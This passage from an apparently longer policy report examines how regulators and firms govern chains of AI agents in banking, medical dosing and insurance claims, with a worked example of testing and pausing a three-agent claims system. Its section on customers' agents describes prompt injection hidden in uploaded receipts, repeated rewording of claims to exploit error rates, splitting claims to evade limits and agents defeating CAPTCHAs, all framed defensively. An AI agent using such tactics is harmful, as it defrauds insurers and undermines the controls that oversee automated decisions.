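Because of the exclusion, the guidance may cover only part of a single decision. Suppose one agent collects a loan applicant's documents, a statistical model calculates a credit score, and a second agent approves or refuses the loan. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the two agents. Even if the bank validated the model perfectly, it could still refuse a creditworthy applicant because the first agent entered a monthly income as an annual one.

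The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. Other laws still apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles the refused customer to specific reasons however many agents took part in the decision. If the bank's records show only the low score and not the wrong income, the bank may give a false reason.

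The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes regulators for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. The criticism is largely fair, although a rule written in April might have needed revision by December. The agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but such a request doesn't create duties.

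Singapore took the opposite approach. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, confirms that the guidelines cover AI agents. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and the firm's own capabilities take effect a year later.

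The guidelines are principles, so each firm decides how to meet them in proportion to its use of AI. They aren't legislation, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when supervising it. Boards have to set a clear risk appetite, which for a group of agents should mean deciding what failure rate to accept. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), firms also answer for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. So a Singapore bank couldn't blame a vendor's document agent for the wrong income figure, at least in its dealings with MAS.

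MAS hasn't specified how to test agents that act on each other's outputs. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reported that MAS would consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. In the meantime, firms have an industry framework called SAFR, which MAS and financial firms published in July (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person has to step in, and what the firm records about consequential decisions. These controls would help a bank explain a bad loan decision afterwards, but not estimate how often such decisions will occur.

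### Medical devices that change or connect

Medical regulators have dealt with connected and changing products for much longer. Suppose a hospital links three agents. An intake agent records a patient's weight as 154 from scales that show pounds. A dosing agent assumes the weight is in kilograms and, at 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, orders 770 mg instead of 350 mg. A pharmacy agent accepts the order because it is below the adult maximum of 800 mg.

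In the United States, the dosing agent would probably be a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other two agents might not be devices, because US law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition. As with the loan, the strictest rules could therefore cover only the middle agent in the chain.

The FDA does have a method for planned changes. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, from December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe each change, explain how it will test and introduce the change, and assess the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

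The dosing agent's maker could use such a plan to retrain its model every six months. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes to its own device, so it wouldn't cover a hospital connecting the device to another vendor's intake agent. FDA guidance from 2017 on devices that exchange data is more relevant. It recommends that manufacturers analyse the risks of the connection, test it, and tell users what input the device requires. A label specifying kilograms would have helped if whoever linked the agents had read it.

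The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more explicit about combinations. If a manufacturer intends its device to work with other equipment, "the whole combination, including the connection system" must be safe. A company that packages several approved devices and sells them as a system must verify that they are compatible. If the combination doesn't fit the devices' original purposes, the law treats the package as a new device and the company takes on a manufacturer's duties. No other law discussed here assigns responsibility for connecting components as clearly, but these rules were written for products that a company sells together. A hospital that links agents for its own use comes under different rules.

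The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI medical devices that need a notified body. A single assessment will cover the requirements of both the Act and medical device law, and existing notified bodies for medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must decide which of the Act's duties it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. A manufacturer designing a device now can't be sure which of those duties will still apply.

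### Liability when every step looked reasonable

If the patient in the dosing example is injured, each vendor has a defence. The intake agent recorded what the scales showed, the dosing agent used the right formula, and the pharmacy agent applied the limit it had. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The hospital is probably the best candidate, because it linked the agents without checking what unit each one used.

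This moves the argument from the agents' actions to the decision to connect them. The hospital could have caught the error by running a weight in pounds through all three agents. Without a standard, the lawyers would have to argue over whether a reasonable hospital would have run that test. The patient could use Singapore's voluntary advice to test agents together as evidence. A hospital that had run thousands of joint tests would be in a much better position, even if it had missed this error.

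Causation raises another difficulty. In the dosing example, correcting the intake agent's record would have prevented the injury, and so would a better check by the pharmacy agent. Both failures are therefore causes in the usual legal sense, and the court mainly has to decide who is responsible. But suppose two agents check the dose, either one's approval is enough to release the drug, and both approve it. Each vendor can then argue that the patient would have received the dose even if its own agent had refused. Courts have ways to stop both vendors from escaping liability in such cases, but these differ between countries, and the outcome is harder to predict.

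The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. The dosing agent could therefore be defective because it accepted a weight without a unit, even though its formula was correct.

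If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €300,000 and finds the hospital 60% responsible and the dosing vendor 40%. If both are liable under this rule and the vendor is bankrupt, the patient can still collect the full €300,000 from the hospital. Under a rule that limited each party to its own share, the patient would get €180,000.

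The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't help the women who lost interviews. They would rely on equality law, which may suit their case better. They don't have to show that the retailer or any agent intended to discriminate. If they can establish facts that suggest discrimination, such as the difference in interview rates, the retailer has to prove that it didn't break the law, and pointing out that each step looked harmless would be a weak defence.

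In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims. Other claims therefore depend mostly on national law and on contracts between the companies. Insurance may not fill the gap. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, found that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The growth figure is weak evidence about agents in particular, because the count starts before ChatGPT existed and includes every kind of dispute over generative AI.

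All these claims depend on records, such as the message with the number 154 and the name of whoever approved the connection. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the AI Act requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, its cause and who is liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have no record of which agent made the error.

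## How can a regulated organisation decide whether to deploy?

Most regulated organisations have so far used agents for work that is easy to check. In their mid-2026 consultations, which included insurers and financial services companies, Reid and colleagues found two common kinds of deployment. Internal agents help staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person can review the result or a program can test it. Agents that deal with customers do much narrower tasks, such as turning submitted documents into structured records or answering questions from a handbook.

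An organisation that has approved only single agents may already be running a multi-agent system. Few organisations connect agents on purpose, but two employees' assistants may edit the same document or compete for the same calendar slot, and coding agents start their own helper agents.

### What insurers have deployed

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI. Nearly two-thirds used it, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and 64% of the uses they reported were internal. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, a law firm's summary of the results, Mitton and Smith (2026) noted that insurers had little appetite for agents in customer-facing work. They thought using agents outside closely controlled situations would be "a very bold choice" compared with the rest of the market.

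Suppliers are more confident. In *Cytora CEO says Zurich proves agentic AI is beyond pilots*, O'Hanlon (2026) reported that Cytora's chief executive said the company's work for Zurich Insurance had taken agents past experimentation. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covered CLARA Analytics' launch of what the company calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for injury claims. Neither a launch nor a supplier's statement is evidence of how often the agents make mistakes on insurance claims.

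Allianz's Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of under A$500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the system has seven agents. A planner starts the work, and others check data security, the policy, the weather and signs of fraud. A payout agent works out the amount, an audit agent summarises the decisions, and a person decides whether to pay.

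Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, updated in March 2026, adds that experienced claims handlers review potential rejections and that managers can compare the agents' outputs with actual outcomes. Allianz says the system saves several days per claim but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the seven agents are together. In April, Allianz Australia (2026) still described the system as piloted.

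In German pet insurance, by contrast, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. That system follows fixed steps. It reads an invoice, compares details such as the date and policy number with the company's records, and sends uncertain cases to a person. Allianz therefore lets a fixed procedure act more independently than a group of agents.

### Why approval stalls

In a conventional risk assessment, the assessor starts with a list of everything a new system will do, considers what could go wrong with each activity, and signs off the list. An ordinary claims program might have 40 actions, which an assessor can work through in a few days. But an agent told to "resolve the customer's claim" could phone a plumber, request more photographs or offer a settlement, and nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. Reid and colleagues found that many agent systems never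 get past experimentation because assessors won't authorise behaviour that they can't characterise.

The assessors' caution is understandable. APRA (2026), which regulates Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large ones in late 2025. It found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess agents. Organisations also relied on checks at a single point in time, which don't suit models whose behaviour changes.

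Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent's job until somebody can list its actions again. This makes approval possible, but it removes much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

One of two alternatives Reid and colleagues suggest is for the agent to submit each plan for approval, so that the assessor doesn't have to approve everything the agent might do. Reviewing 100 plans a day at three minutes each would take five hours of staff time. A good plan can also fail at a handoff after approval.

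Another option is to treat the agent like an apprentice and give it more freedom as it builds up a record under supervision. The organisation has to pay for supervision while it waits for the evidence. Unlike an apprentice, an agent can't be held answerable for its mistakes, so the supervisor keeps all the responsibility. The record may also suddenly lose its value if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

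An organisation can also decline to deploy. This is sensible when a failure would be serious, irreversible and too rare to measure, for example if agents could refuse disability claims on their own. But APRA warns that failing to adopt AI may put a business at a strategic disadvantage. It also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls, often with only a written policy to stop them, so a decision not to deploy may not keep agents out.

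For most regulated organisations, the best choice is probably to start with a narrow job and build up evidence under supervision.

### An example: three agents for household claims

Suppose an Australian insurer wants to use agents to handle claims of up to A$2,000 for household goods damaged by leaks. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) An intake agent reads the claim form, photographs and receipts, then fills in a structured record. An assessment agent compares the record with the policy and proposes an amount. A payment agent pays it and writes to the customer. The insurer expects 100 claims a day, averaging A$800.

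**Boundary and tier.** The system includes the three agents, the shared claims file, the policy database, the payment software and the handlers who take over difficult claims. A vendor runs the underlying model, so the insurer also records the model version. Customers log in and submit claims through a web form. As long as the customers are people, the insurer governs every agent and the system is in the singular tier. A customer who pastes in a chatbot's description of the leak doesn't change the tier, because the chatbot never interacts with the insurer's agents.

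**Limits on action.** The payment software blocks any payment that exceeds A$2,000, takes the day's total above A$100,000, or goes to a bank account that has been on file for less than 30 days. If the assessment agent proposes to reject or reduce a claim, a handler decides. A storm might bring 1,000 claims, but the agents can pay only about 125 average claims before they reach the daily limit. The insurer arranges for extra handlers to take the rest, because raising the limit would give the agents more freedom in the conditions where it has tested them least.

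The insurer accepts different failure rates for different errors because the losses fall on different people. It accepts overpayments on up to 2% of claims because it bears that loss itself and can weigh it against its savings. If it overpaid 2% of 25,000 claims a year by an average of A$300, it would lose A$150,000, half the A$300,000 it expects to save on handling. Customers lose money from underpayments and may not notice, so the insurer allows only 1%, the rate it found in an audit of its human handlers. The limit is 0.1% for money or personal data that reaches the wrong person.

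To test the whole chain, the insurer runs 3,000 past claims through all three agents, starting from the original documents. Experienced handlers first recheck the original decisions, since some were wrong. The agents underpay 60 claims, or 2%. The intake agent had passed its own test because every item it recorded was correct. But when a photograph showed two receipts, it often recorded only one, so the assessment agent calculated the right amount for an incomplete list.

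The insurer makes the intake agent count the receipts and asks customers to confirm the list of items before payment. It then tests 3,000 different claims, with staff playing the customers.

| Failure | Limit | Found in 3,000 claims | Upper bound in testing (95% confidence) | Estimate for deployment (upper bound × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 2% | 12 | 0.65% | 1.9% |
| Underpayment by more than A$50 | 1% | 3 | 0.26% | 0.8% |
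| Money or data reaches the wrong person | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10% | 0.3% |

The last column uses the same safety factor as the help desk. The first two results are within their limits. The third isn't, even though the test found no failures of that kind, because 3,000 claims are too few to show that such failures are rare enough.

The insurer therefore approves only a pilot, in which a handler checks every payment and letter before it goes out. Mistakes that the handler catches still count as agent failures. Because the pilot uses real claims, its results don't need a safety factor for the difference between simulation and reality, as long as its customers are typical. If 3,000 claims produce no failure of the third kind, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below about 0.1%. At 100 claims per working day, this takes six weeks.

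The head of claims is the accountable person and accepts the remaining risk by name. A project manager would be a poor choice because the job may end at launch, and so would the vendor, because it doesn't decide claims. The head of claims must be able to stop payments without anyone's approval, and needs a deputy for nights and weekends if the agents keep working then.

**Pausing and reassessment.** The insurer stops the agents if any of these happens:

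- money or personal data reaches the wrong person, even once
- a weekly check of 200 claims finds five or more overpayments
- claims wait more than a day for a handler.

The organisation reassesses the system before adding an agent or a new type of claim, whenever the vendor changes the model, and when customers' agents start submitting claims.

The insurer can pause the agents only if people can take over. Handling 100 claims at 20 minutes each takes about 33 hours, so the insurer needs five trained handlers available every day. APRA expects credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations. If the insurer has cut those five jobs to achieve its savings, the head of claims will find it very hard to stop the agents.

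### When a customer's agent submits the claim

Customers' agents are already in use in parts of the insurance business. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported in December that the marketplaces The Zebra and Insurify had begun letting personal agents compare quotes. Agents are also phoning insurers, according to Insurance Business' *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (2026). Shopping for a policy is a different task from making a claim, but an agent with a customer's login could do both.

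Suppose a customer gives an agent their login and tells it to claim for a leak and get as much money as possible. The insurer's own agents haven't changed, but the insurer no longer governs every agent in the system. If the customer's agent identifies itself and the insurer can rely on it to follow agreed terms, the system is federated. Reid and colleagues put Allianz's food-spoilage system in the federated tier, among services to which trusted customers might connect their own agents. If the agent doesn't identify itself, or the insurer can't rely on it to follow the terms, the environment is open.

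Some of the earlier evidence no longer holds:

| Earlier evidence | What changes | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment software blocks payments over A$2,000 | An agent could split a A$6,000 loss into three claims | Yes, but the insurer also needs a limit per policy |
| The payment agent reads the assessment agent's records correctly | The format is the same, but the mix of claims may differ | Mostly |
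| Error rates from past claims | People submitted those claims, and few would have tried again and again | No |
| The customer confirms the list of items | The agent may confirm it without asking the customer | No |
| A login identifies the claimant | It identifies only the account | No |
| Five handlers can take over | Agents may submit many more claims than people do | Unknown until the insurer measures the new volume |

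Repeated attempts can make the error rates most misleading. Suppose the insurer's agents wrongly accept a certain type of uncovered claim 4% of the time. A person who files once has a 4% chance of getting paid. If the attempts are independent, an agent that rewords the claim and files it 20 times has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting it accepted at least once. A popular personal agent could also make the same mistake for thousands of customers at once.

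A customer's agent could also upload documents containing hidden instructions for the insurer's agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for agents, that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours. Moltbook is unusual, so the number is a poor guide to how often this would happen with insurance claims, but an attacker could use the same technique in a receipt.

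A separate channel for agents would help with customers who honestly declare them, but an undeclared agent could still use the ordinary form. CAPTCHA tests are a weak barrier because capable agents increasingly get past them. Payment companies have made more progress in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase. Insurers would need something similar for claims.

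Until then, the insurer should design for an open environment. It can deny the agent that reads uploads any access to payments or other customers' files, and send second attempts at a claim to a handler. Handlers can phone customers to confirm the list of items. The insurer should then retest the whole chain with simulated customer agents, some careless, persistent or dishonest. Handlers should decide all claims from declared agents until the results are in. Undeclared agents will still get through, and the insurer won't know how many.

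### What the assessment file can claim

Without a standard, the insurer can't truthfully write that its system has passed a recognised multi-agent test, and no test result would justify calling it "safe" without qualification. It can record what people did and what they observed. At the start of the pilot, the file could contain these statements:

- On a given date, named versions of the three agents processed 3,000 past claims together, with 12 overpayments, 3 underpayments and no case of money or data reaching the wrong person.
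- The payment software blocked all 50 test payments that broke a limit.
- The insurer set its limits before testing and recorded its reasons.
- The head of claims accepted the remaining risk for a supervised pilot of six weeks.

Writing "The agents overpay 0.4% of claims" in the file would be misleading, because 0.4% is the rate in one test and the insurer estimates that the rate in deployment could be as high as 1.9%. The file should also include the first test, with its 60 underpayments, so that readers can see what went wrong and what the insurer changed.

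The insurer should list the important things it doesn't know:

- how many claims come from undeclared agents
- whether the error rates hold during a major storm
- how the agents will behave after the vendor's next update
- whether money or data will reach the wrong person in fewer than one claim in 1,000.

Each entry in the written list of unknowns needs an owner, a review date and a temporary measure, such as sending all claims to handlers for the first day after an update. If internal audit lacked the skills to check the tests, the file should include that too. The insurer's lawyers may dislike the list because a claimant could use it in court. But it helps the head of claims decide what to test next, and a file without it would mislead the board.

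### Contracts, auditors and insurance

Purchasing contracts are probably the easiest way to fill part of the gap. APRA found little evidence that contracts with AI suppliers dealt specifically with audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. It also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. The insurer in the example could ask its vendor for:

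- 30 days' notice of a model update, with the old version available until the insurer has repeated its tests
- notice of any relevant incident within a day
- logs that show which model version handled each claim
- permission for an outside auditor to examine the service.

A large vendor may refuse some of these terms, especially to a small insurer. The insurer should record the refusal and either narrow the agents' job or find another vendor. Even with a good contract, the insurer remains responsible to its regulator, and the contract doesn't bind customers' agents. The insurer could use its policy terms to require customers to declare their agents, but it would still have trouble detecting undeclared ones.

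An outside auditor can check that the file is accurate. The auditor could rerun 300 of the test claims, compare the model versions on file with those in use, and attempt a payment that should be blocked. This would give the board good evidence that the tests took place as described. However, the auditor can't confirm that 2% is an acceptable overpayment rate, because there is no agreed benchmark. The checks also need repeating after major changes, or they become another assessment at a single point in time.

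The insurer can also buy cover for its own agents' mistakes. An underwriter's questions may expose weaknesses that staff have missed, and a high price or an exclusion is a useful warning. A low price is weaker evidence, because underwriters have few past claims to base it on if AI losses lag behind adoption. An Allianz report published in November 2026 considers why such a lag may occur.

Before relying on a policy, the insurer should ask in writing whether it covers a wrong payment when no single agent malfunctioned, and whether the cover shrinks if one faulty model update affects many policyholders at once. Insurance is most useful for overpayments, where the loss is only money, and much less useful for leaks of personal data, which money can't undo.
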